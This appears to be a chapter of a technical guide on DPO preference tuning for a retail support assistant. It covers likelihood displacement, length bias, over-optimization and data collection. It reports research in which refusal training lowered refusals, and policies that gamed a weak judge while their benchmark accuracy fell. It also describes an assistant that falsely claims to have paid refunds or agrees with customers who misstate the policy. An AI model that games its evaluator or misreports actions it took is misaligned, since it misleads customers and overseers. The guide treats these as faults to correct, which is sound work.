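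The significance of a fall in log-probability also depends on how it is spread across the reply's tokens. In a reply of 50 tokens, a drop of 4 could mean that each token became about 8% less likely, which may only reflect a wider choice of wording. The same drop could instead come entirely from the word "opened" in "I've opened a refund request", in which case the model has unlearned the behaviour the team was trying to teach.

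Some decline in the likelihood of the chosen answers is normal. The reference model has usually had SFT on these answers, so they resemble its own output. The average of log[π/π_ref] over that output equals minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) found that quality first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, then declined past a certain point. A falling curve is therefore a reason to read the model's answers, but it doesn't prove that training has failed.

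### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that displacement can move probability to an answer with the opposite meaning. They first trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" gained much of the lost probability. Other shifts were harmless, as when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" and probability moved from "Yes" to the same word with different capitalization or spacing.

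"Unintentional Unalignment" explains how DPO can make unrelated or opposite words more likely. Each update moves the model along the difference between the vectors that represent the chosen and rejected tokens. If those tokens are "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes much of the negation they share, and the remaining direction can point toward unrelated words or toward opposites such as "Yes".

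Razin and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, each model wrote two answers. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the better one. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the models to prefer one refusal to another.

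After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Write S_c for the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and S_r for the same sum over the rejected answer. Then

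CHES = S_c · S_r − S_c · S_c

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. Calculating it takes one pass through the dataset without any training. In tests on general preference data, CHES ranked groups of pairs correctly by how much displacement they caused, while a count of the edits between the two texts did not.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

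These results are a reason for caution with closely matched pairs. The two replies in the shop's kettle pair share most of their wording but do different things. If both replies open a request and one is slightly warmer, the pair seems more like the pairs of two refusals. The team can't judge the risk from shared wording alone, so it needs CHES or a trial run that tracks the chosen answers' probability. If a shop has 2,000 pairs, filtering as strictly as Razin and colleagues did would leave only 100 to 300. Adding an SFT term discards less data and is probably the better remedy to try first.

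The refusal data was an extreme case. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there.

### Later work on displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* attributes displacement mostly to similarity between the two answers in a pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that an update from one pair also shifts related answers in other pairs, and suggests this as another possible cause. Support data seems especially prone to this because a shop's replies reuse the same few phrases. Lowering the probability of "you'll see the money within two working days" in one pair may make a correct delivery estimate less likely elsewhere.

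More recent papers question whether teams should discard difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes MixDPO, which keeps them and orders training examples by difficulty (curriculum learning). On Llama-3-8B, it outperformed both DPO with an SFT term and DPOP, a DPO variant that penalizes the model when the chosen answer's probability falls below its reference value. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them only as signals of which direction is better, rather than in a DPO-style loss.

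*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the penalty built into the loss, replacing the KL distance with other measures of how far the policy has moved. It proves a condition that such a measure must meet to resist displacement, though meeting it may not be enough. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks, with less displacement and more resistance to over-optimization, but the main tests used one model and one dataset. None of these methods has enough evidence behind it to replace DPO plus an SFT term as a small team's default.

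### Why answers grow longer

DPO can make answers longer without making them better. Preference data often favours longer answers, and the implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.02, an answer of 50 tokens gains 1 and an answer of 150 tokens gains 3. So when the chosen answer is the longer one, training can easily widen its margin over the rejected answer by making every token slightly more likely.

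Smaller models seem more prone to this. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained much more of the variation in the smallest model, and it also explained more in models held close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features of the data.

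Length normalization divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, so the score no longer changes merely because an answer has more tokens. For example, a 40-token answer with a total log-probability of −40 averages −1.0 per token, while a 120-token answer with a total of −96 averages −0.8. The longer answer scores higher after normalization, despite its lower total.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) bases its loss on this average. Without the normalization, the paper's 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced long, repetitive text. Its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with a baseline's, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. DPO's reference model already removes part of the length effect, because a long answer has a low probability under both the reference model and the model being trained. In the same study, DPO's answers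 were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so normalization doesn't guarantee shorter answers than DPO's.

R-DPO instead adds α × (chosen length − rejected length) to DPO's margin. When the chosen answer is much longer, this term supplies part of the margin, so the pair changes the model less. In the 2024 experiments, this kind of correction changed how quality varied with KL distance but didn't stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse. If the shop's staff tend to choose longer replies, correcting the pairs is safer than relying on the loss to remove the bias.

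### Over-optimization

DPO can still over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. As the models moved further from the reference model, win rates rose, peaked and fell, following the same formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to RLHF. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

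The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model, performed worst and began to over-optimize almost immediately. This differs from Gao and colleagues' RLHF experiment, where a smaller policy did not over-optimize sooner. A likely reason is that in DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a small policy means a small reward model. In RLHF, a team can train a small policy against a larger reward model.

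Training statistics were little help in finding the best version. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to win rate. With SFT, by contrast, a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

### Which variant suits which data

Researchers have proposed dozens of DPO variants. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) groups them by whether they change the data, the training process, the constraint on the policy, or a property of the model such as answer length. Four of these variants matter most for a product team.

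**KTO** works with single ratings, such as a customer's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It compares each answer's implicit reward with a baseline estimated from the policy's KL distance, then pushes good answers above the baseline and bad ones below it. Separate weights for good and bad answers let a team compensate when one kind is rare. KTO suits a team with thousands of ratings and no pairs. It is hard to recommend for paired data because it scored 2 to 7 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Meng and colleagues' set-ups.

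**ORPO**, introduced by Hong and colleagues, combines SFT and preference tuning in one training run. Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a term that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the answer's average probability per token. ORPO needs no reference model, which makes it attractive to teams that want a simple setup. But *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from running SFT first and then training with only ORPO's preference term. On Llama 3.1 8B, this change raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO.

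**SimPO** also drops the reference model. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [average log-probability of y_c − average log-probability of y_r] − γ)

where γ is a target margin by which the chosen answer should win. SimPO addresses an oddity of DPO, which rewards an answer for becoming more likely relative to the reference model, however unlikely it was to begin with. Among training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, Meng and colleagues found that almost half still had a rejected answer with the higher average log-probability. SimPO cut training time by about 20% and memory by about 10% compared with ordinary DPO, although storing the reference values in advance removes the memory advantage.

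SimPO's disadvantage is that it has no explicit constraint keeping the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed reasonably close anyway, which they credit to a low learning rate and varied training data. A shop's data covers only orders, deliveries and returns, so its policy may drift further.

**IPO** suits labels that are almost certain. If every judge always prefers one answer, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when the reward gap is infinite, so DPO keeps widening the margin and beta does little to stop it. IPO sets a finite target instead:

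loss = (log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] − 1/(2β))²

With beta at 0.1, the target gap is 5. Changes of +2 and −3 reach it, so the loss is zero. If the gap grows beyond 5, IPO pushes it back. A fixed target suits the refund fault because staff will nearly always agree on it. In the Pythia experiments, IPO was also less prone to over-optimization than DPO. But changes of −4 and −9 reach the same target, so IPO doesn't prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

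### How much the choice matters

Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. The most careful test of that view is by Gorbatovski and colleagues, who compared eight losses on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tried at least six values of beta, and usually several learning rates, for each loss.

On summarization with a 3-billion-parameter model, every loss produced a model that won between 87% and 93% of comparisons. On general instructions with Llama 3.1 8B, the losses that compare the two answers in a pair (DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) scored 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard. Four other losses, which push each chosen answer up and each rejected answer down separately, scored 13.5% to 17.3%. Before any preference tuning, the model scored 2.6%. Among the losses that compare answers, the choice mattered much less than whether the team did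 preference tuning at all.

*SimPO* reports a larger advantage over DPO on a similar Llama model, 23.4% to 15.9% on ArenaHard. Meng and colleagues tuned their baselines too, so careless testing isn't an obvious explanation for the gap. But results can depend heavily on the range of hyperparameters each study tried. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiment, DPO did best on Llama 3.1 8B with a beta of 0.003, far below the usual 0.1. No loss did best in every test. On Mistral 7B, SimPO led on ArenaHard and IPO led on AlpacaEval 2.

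The weaker group includes Cal-DPO, which Lambert lists as a simple way to reduce displacement. Keeping the chosen answer's probability up may therefore reduce general quality, so a team should do it only after seeing harmful displacement. KTO wasn't in the comparison, but it also scores each answer separately, so it may have the same weakness when pairs are available.

DPO is a sensible default for the shop, partly because of how much SFT data it has. The shop has 3,000 SFT examples, and when Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 2,000 to 10,000, DPO and IPO did better than most of the alternatives. These tests used AI judges and general requests, though, so the methods may rank differently for a support assistant.

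### Settings for a first run

Training should start from the SFT model. For full fine-tuning, a peak learning rate between 0.0000005 and 0.000001 is a good starting range, roughly a tenth of a typical SFT rate or less. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, often about ten times as high. Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO runs used a beta of 0.1, batches of 64 and a peak learning rate of 0.000001, reached after a 150-step warm-up. That warm-up is too long for the shop. With 2,000 pairs at that batch size, one epoch (a pass through the data) takes about 31 steps, so even three epochs would end before the learning rate reached its peak. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the first 3% of training as the warm-up.

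One epoch is enough for a first run. A second or third can help when there are only a few hundred or a few thousand pairs, but given the Pythia results, the team should save a copy of the model every quarter of an epoch and compare all the copies.

A team that changes the loss also has to change beta. Standard DPO multiplies beta by a difference between sums over tokens, whereas SimPO and ORPO use averages. These were the best values across Gorbatovski and colleagues' four Llama and Mistral set-ups:

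| Loss | Divides by length? | Best beta |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 0.003 to 0.05 |
| IPO | No | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| ORPO | Yes | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| SimPO | Yes | 0.5 to 2.0 |

If both answers in the earlier example have 50 tokens, the changes of +2 and −3 give a total difference of 5 but an average difference of only 0.1 per token. If the team uses DPO's beta of 0.1 with a length-normalized loss, the margin moves by only 0.01, and the pair keeps influencing training at almost full strength however well the model has learned it. If the team uses SimPO's beta of 2 in standard DPO, the margin rises to 10, and the pair has almost no further effect on training.

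The right beta also depends on the goal. The very low DPO betas in the table did best on general benchmarks, where the SFT models were weak and had much to gain from large changes. Meng and colleagues likewise suspect that staying close to a weak reference model helps little. The shop wants to correct a few faults in a model that otherwise works, so it should start at 0.1 and go lower only if the faults remain.

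During training, the team should plot the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers separately, on held-out pairs. Dividing a reward by beta gives the change in the answer's log-probability, so with beta at 0.1, a chosen reward of −0.4 means the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 4. It is a good sign if the rejected curve falls while the chosen one stays level or dips slightly. If both fall steeply, the margin between them may still be growing, so a plot of the margin alone would hide the problem.

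The team should also have each saved copy answer a fixed set of customer messages, then track the average reply length and count how many replies open a refund request, claim to have paid a refund, or do something else. Both reward curves cover only replies that appear in the pairs, so they don't show whether the third group is growing. If it is, staff should read those replies before training continues.

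## What preference data is needed, and how much?

A product team needs pairs that contrast a mistake its current model makes with a better answer of similar length, format and style. For a narrow product such as the shop's assistant, one or two thousand pairs are a sensible first batch. The easiest ways to make pairs, such as asking a good model and a poor one the same question, also introduce differences in style, and the team's model may learn those instead of what the team wanted to teach it.

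### The record

The prompt in each preference pair should contain everything the assistant will see in use. For the shop, that means the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of every conversation), the return policy, the order record and any earlier messages. If the labeler saw a tracking page that the prompt leaves out, the pair can teach the model to invent delivery dates, as an SFT example can.

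OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide to DPO on the company's hosted service, describes each record as one line of a text file with fields for the input, the preferred output and the non-preferred output. It also helps to record, in fields the training software ignores, which model version wrote each answer, who labelled the pair and why they chose as they did. Without this information, developers can't trace unwanted behaviour back to the pairs that caused it.

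### Comparing the model's own answers

The standard method is to sample two answers to the same prompt from the SFT model and have a staff member pick the better one. The rejected answers are then ones the model actually produces, so making them less likely changes what customers see. Because both answers come from the same model, differences in style between them are mostly random.

Staff time is the main expense. At two minutes each, 2,000 comparisons take 67 hours, and in many of them the replies don't differ in a useful way. Suppose the SFT model wrongly claims to have paid a refund in 30% of its replies to refund requests. Two sampled replies will include one with the false claim and one without it 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), while a set of four will include both kinds 75% of the time. If the model makes the mistake in only 5% of replies, a set of four will include both kinds just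 19% of the time. In that case, the team should sample many more replies and search them for phrases like "I've refunded".

Staff may favour whichever reply is longer or warmer, and the reply they prefer may still be poor. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove for a simplified setting that DPO leaves a good answer's probability unchanged if the data never include that answer. In a real model all answers share the same parameters, so the probability does change, but the loss doesn't control whether it rises or falls. If the shop's model never admits that an order record is missing, training it on comparisons of its own replies won't teach it to.

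Even a small share of the model's own answers can help. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers from other models, then replaced some of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself. Replacing 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen answers were poorer, the score rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Replacing 20% did no better than replacing 10% in either case.

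### Correcting a draft

When every sample is wrong, a staff member can edit the best one and pair the edited version with the original. This takes longer than choosing between two replies, but it supplies a good answer that the model would not have written.

SFT alone may provide much of DPO's benefit. Pan and colleagues show that if the chosen answers stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the current model, DPO with a small beta is close to SFT on the chosen answers plus a pull toward the reference model. In their experiment, this version of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for further SFT on the same chosen answers. A team whose pairs are all corrections should therefore try SFT on the corrected replies first.

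The derivation assumes that the two answers are independent, though, and a lightly edited answer depends heavily on its draft. The draft and the correction have identical probabilities up to the first changed word, so these cancel in the DPO loss. DPO training therefore concentrates on the change from "I've refunded" to "I've opened a refund request" and whatever follows it, whereas much of SFT's training is on words that were already fine. But such closely matched pairs may cause likelihood displacement, which is a reason to add an SFT term to the loss. The model will also learn editors' habits, so if they add an apology to every draft they edit, it will apologize more.

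### LLM judges

An LLM judge uses a written rubric to pick the better answer or score each one. This is much cheaper than staff time. GPT-4o's labels for the 271,000 prompts in Tülu 3's preference data cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The shop's rubric should put facts before impressions. A reply that claims an action the assistant can't take loses outright. Next, a reply that misstates the policy loses to one that gets it right, and tone matters only if the replies are still tied.

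AI judges and people often disagree. Geng and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and coin tosses would give 50%. The shop can't assume its own judge will match the GPT-4 figure, because newer judges are stronger and agreement depends heavily on how close the answers are. The team can measure agreement by having the judge label 200 pairs that staff have already labelled.

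The judge's mistakes matter more when they follow a pattern. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that length and formatting bias judges, as does similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the answer. A judge may therefore favour text in its own style. If it favours bulleted lists, thousands of labels will share that bias, and DPO will train the model to add lists to replies that need only one sentence.

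Training against a weak judge can do serious harm that doesn't show up in the judge's scores. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with online DPO on models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using several judges. When the judge was a small reward model based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model, some policies beat the SFT model in over 90% of that judge's comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. The drops were smaller with stronger reward models. A team should use a different judge for testing than for labelling, and have staff read a sample of the answers.

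### A brand voice from 500 synthetic pairs

OpenAI's guide uses two system prompts to make preference pairs for a fictional company that wants an upbeat support assistant. The code starts with ten customer questions and has GPT-4.1 mini write 49 related ones for each, which gives 500 prompts. The same model then answers each prompt twice, once as an "outrageously friendly" agent and once as a terse agent "with no empathy or politeness". The friendly answer is saved as the chosen one, and a neutral system prompt replaces both originals so that training teaches the model to be friendly without an instruction.

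The code uses 80% of the pairs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and trains GPT-4.1 mini for two epochs with a beta of 0.1. GPT-4.1 graded the tone of the test replies from 0 to 4, and the average rose by 0.45 after training, from a starting score of 2.53. The guide describes the dataset as an illustration. For real use, it recommends SFT on some of the preferred answers, then DPO on a carefully collected dataset, usually of thousands to tens of thousands of pairs.

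The gain is hard to interpret. Under the rubric, one exclamation mark or emoji can raise a polite reply from 2 to 3, so adding "Hi!" to 45% of the replies could account for the whole gain. The prompts are also grouped by topic, and the code splits them into training and test sets without shuffling, so nearly all the test questions are variations on one original question about faster shipping. The friendlier tone did carry over to this topic, which was almost absent from the training pairs, but the test has almost no questions about returns or broken products.

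The pairs also teach less than their number suggests, because the assistant would rarely write the curt answer anyway. Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x)]^(1/β)

Here π_c and π_r are the probabilities of answer y among the chosen and the rejected answers. Suppose that before training 90% of replies are polite, 9% enthusiastic and 1% curt. Eliminating every curt reply frees only 1% of the probability. The balance between polite and enthusiastic replies matters more, but the pairs contain no ordinary polite answers, so any shift in that balance has to come from generalization.

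Such pairs would not fix the shop's refund fault either. If friendly and curt answers claim a refund equally often, the ratio for that behaviour is about 1 and the pairs give training no signal to change it. If friendly answers do it more often, because eager agents promise more, training makes the fault worse. The guide's one printed comparison shows a mild case of this. When asked about faster delivery, the original model replied that it depends on the store's policies, while the tuned model said there was "a good chance" of an upgrade. The new reply is warmer, but it raises hopes that nobody has checked against the policy.

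A more useful pair for tone would have a polite reply from the SFT model as the rejected answer and a warmer rewrite with the same facts as the chosen one. The shop would have to train with open-source tools in any case. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for the evaluation service that graded the guide's replies.

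### Delta learning

Another way to get answers of unequal quality is to use two models and always prefer the stronger one's answer. Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that the quality gap, or delta, between two answers can improve a model beyond the quality of either, even if SFT on the better answer would make the model worse.

One experiment used the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from the Tülu 3 project. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones, so no judge was used to compare them. DPO on these pairs raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data, which came from much larger models with GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5, so its answers were about as good as those the 8-billion-parameter model could already write.

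The quality of the chosen answers still mattered until they reached the level of the model in training, after which better ones added little. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is well below that level, produced a gain of only 2.1 points. Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers helped up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, but no further. When the chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model of 14 or 32 billion, the trained model got worse, and the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so good that training suppressed useful behaviour.

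A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how far DPO can extrapolate from a difference between chosen and rejected answers. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. SFT on the three-heading answers instead lowered the average to 4.4. The pairs had taught the model to write more headings, but not when to stop. If the shop's chosen replies tend to have two apologies and the rejected ones have one, the assistant could learn to apologize in every sentence.

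Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They built datasets that varied the two separately. Better chosen answers with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while a wider gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4. Quality and gap were not changed by equal amounts, but quality also had the larger effect per point of reward-model score.

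The teams disagree partly because they measured different things. AlpacaEval 2 compares chat answers, while Geng and colleagues' average comes mostly from tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following exact instructions. On Pan and colleagues' mathematics and knowledge tests, improving the chosen answers added only 0.7 to 3.0 points. A support reply is closer to chat, so the shop should choose only answers it would be happy to send.

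### When style predicts the label

Two models differ in style as well as in quality. Curci and colleagues calculate how well a single style feature predicts which answer is the chosen one. If the feature appears in a share p_c of the stronger model's answers and a share p_r of the weaker model's, the accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%. Someone who always picks the answer with bullets, and guesses at random when both or neither have them, will be right 75% of the time. Only the chosen answer has bullets in 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7), and only the rejected one does in 6% (0.2 × 0.3). Random guesses are right in half of the remaining 38%, which adds 19% to the 56%.

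Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't stop style from predicting the preference label, because the differences in style between the models stay the same. Overall averages can also hide the problem. If the stronger model uses more bullets than the weaker one in delivery answers but fewer in returns answers, their average bullet counts may match even though bullets still predict the label within each topic.

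Curci and colleagues tested whether this matters in training, using the preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B, in which an LLM judge ranked answers from many models. DPO on this data raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. They then replaced all the answers with ones from one larger model and one smaller model, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. Across several such pairs of models, the average result was a loss of 0.14 points.

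Length was one feature that could distinguish chosen from rejected answers. When Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, and the median difference was 510 characters. But pairs from OLMo 2 models had almost no difference in length and still gave poor results. For two model pairs, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected answers to mathematics questions using formatting features such as bold text, but not length. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair and 100% for the other. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means that formatting alone separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

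The evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect, because the researchers didn't change style while holding everything else fixed. The single-pair data also lacked a judge. In another test without a judge, they drew answers from nine models, sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score and labelled the answer from the higher tier as preferred. Three of the four models they trained did better than with single pairs. Gemma 2 2B's average gain, for example, rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. All of them gained much less than with the judged data, so variety seems to solve only part of the problem.

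These results show limits to delta learning but don't overturn the 8-billion-parameter result, because Curci and colleagues wrote the answers with different models and trained different models. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 combined delta-learning pairs with judged ones. A small team that wants to use pairs from two models should at least mix in pairs from other sources and test for style differences before training.

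### How many pairs are enough

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used the fewest preference pairs of any published test, on a sonnet-writing task. The SFT model scored about 41.5 on a measure of character overlap with reference poems. DPO after SFT raised that score by 0.28 points with 65 pairs and by 0.19 with 97. A set of 325 pairs gave no improvement, but it reused 65 prompts, so the prompts were no more varied.

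About a thousand preference pairs can be enough to improve a model. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 16,500 mathematics pairs. They also tried training on only the pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality, as scored by an LLM judge. The top 1,000 raised accuracy by up to about 2 points, and the top 5,000 did about as well as the full set. The comparison was only with the full set, so 5,000 pairs picked at random might have been enough too.

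Reasoning is a different skill from support, and the shop needs to correct a few specific faults rather than improve a broad ability, so it probably needs fewer pairs than OpenAI's tens of thousands. The best way to find out how many is to train on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pairs and compare the resulting models on the same customer messages. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 pairs makes no difference, staff can stop labelling.

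### Wrong labels and close pairs

Random labelling mistakes mainly increase the number of pairs a team needs. If 20% of labels are wrong, the average gradient at the start of training is 60% as strong as with clean labels (0.8 − 0.2). By a rough statistical rule, the team then needs about 2.8 times as many pairs for an equally clear signal (1 / 0.6²). Geng and colleagues' results suggest a similar tolerance. Their rule of preferring the larger model's response disagreed with GPT-4o on 19.5% of pairs, but training on the rule's labels gave a benchmark average of 63.4, compared with 62.9 for GPT-4o's labels. Adding pairs doesn't correct a mistake that always favours the same style, because the new pairs repeat it.

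For most preference data, nobody can say for certain which labels are wrong. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) has no ground truth for checking data-cleaning methods, so it compares them by evaluating the models trained on their output. The shop, however, can check labels about who may grant a refund against its written policy.

A higher benchmark score doesn't prove that the labels were right, either. Lee and colleagues trained a model on pairs that labelled an answer with the wrong final result as better than one with the right result, and its mathematics accuracy still rose slightly above the starting model's 71.1%. Labelling the right answer as better worked best, at 73.0%, so the labels had some effect, but much of the gain came from something else in the pairs. The shop should therefore count false refund claims rather than rely on a general score.

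Preference pairs are less useful for DPO when their two answers are similar in quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* divided a large dataset by the gap between the answers' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each part. Results got steadily worse as the gap shrank. The paper's method, MixDPO, therefore drops the rejected answer from the closest pairs and trains on the preferred one with an SFT loss. Compared with ordinary DPO, MixDPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered the ArenaHard score from 20.4% to 16.6%.

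Two replies can be worded alike but differ greatly in quality, as the kettle replies do. If staff can't decide which of two replies is better, the shop can leave the pair out, or add one of them to its SFT data if it is good enough.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Several methods are designed to pick the most valuable preference pairs. *Less is More* (2025) favours pairs with a large margin between the preferred and rejected answers, and reports strong results from 25% of the data in online training. But a large margin is no use if the model already prefers the right answer. The value of a pair also depends on the model and how the team trains it, as *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues.

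*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DOTA. It compares the probabilities that the current model gives to the two answers in a pair to estimate how much training on that pair would change the model. DOTA uses these estimates to choose promising prompts before generating answers, which avoids generating answers that training would never use. On models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut computation to about a third without reducing quality.

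Random selection is a strong baseline for choosing preference data. Oh and colleagues compared it with a method that finds the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then selects the pairs with the widest margin in implicit reward. This selective method had no consistent advantage and took about 20 times as long per round, but it prevented some severe failures. With the weak DeBERTa judge, Gemma 2B lost an average of 12 points of benchmark accuracy under random selection, with large differences between runs, but less than half a point under the selective method.

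For a shop that labels 2,000 pairs, such a system saves too little computation to be justified. Staff already know which kinds of message cause trouble, so they can pick messages at random within each kind.

### A specification for the support assistant

The shop could start with 2,000 training pairs, each from a different customer message:

| Kind of message | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
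|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions about orders, deliveries and returns | 800 | Correct and clear | Vague or padded |
| Refunds and other actions that need staff | 500 | Opens a request | Claims to have acted |
| Missing or incomplete order records | 300 | Admits the gap | Guesses |
| Customers who misstate the policy | 200 | Corrects them politely | Agrees with them |
| Stolen cards | 200 | Helps those reporting theft, refuses those using the card | Does the opposite |

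Some of the refund messages should come with an order record that shows a completed refund. In those cases, the right reply says that the shop has paid the refund. Without them, the model may learn never to mention a completed refund.

**Sources.** For each message, the SFT model writes four replies, and staff pick a better and a worse one that differ on the point in question. If all four are wrong, staff correct the best one. Staff should first label 500 pairs spread across the rows of the table, and the team should train on those and read the results. The newly trained model can then write the replies for the remaining pairs. An LLM judge can take over labeling the ordinary questions if it agrees with staff about as often as staff agree with each other.

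**Double labelling.** Two people should independently label 400 of the pairs, with the option to call the replies equal. If each person is right with probability q and their mistakes are independent, they agree on a fraction q² + (1 − q)² of the pairs, so 85% agreement would mean each is right about 92% of the time. On refunds, agreement below about 95% probably means the labelling instructions are unclear, and the team should rewrite them before labelling more pairs.

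Before training, the team should check whether style alone predicts which reply was chosen. It can fit a simple classifier on some of the pairs, using only the differences between the two replies in length, bullet points, exclamation marks, apologies and greetings, and test it on the others. With 2,000 pairs, the classifier will usually score between 48% and 52% if style doesn't predict the label. A score of 60% means that style predicts some of the labels. The team can then find the feature responsible and add pairs with the opposite pattern, such as some where the shorter reply wins. It should repeat the check within each kind of message, although with only 200 pairs the score can range from 43% to 57% by chance. A feature can acceptably predict the label if the team wants to change it, such as padding in ordinary replies.

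Another 400 messages should be held out of training. The team should split the data by customer and keep near-identical questions in the same set, so that the model isn't tested on questions it saw in training. Half of the held-out messages need labelled pairs, for tracking the rewards of chosen and rejected answers during training. The other half are for one final blind comparison between the SFT model and the tuned one. With 200 comparisons, a win rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to confirm a clear improvement but not a slight one.

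## How much does preference tuning add to supervised fine-tuning?

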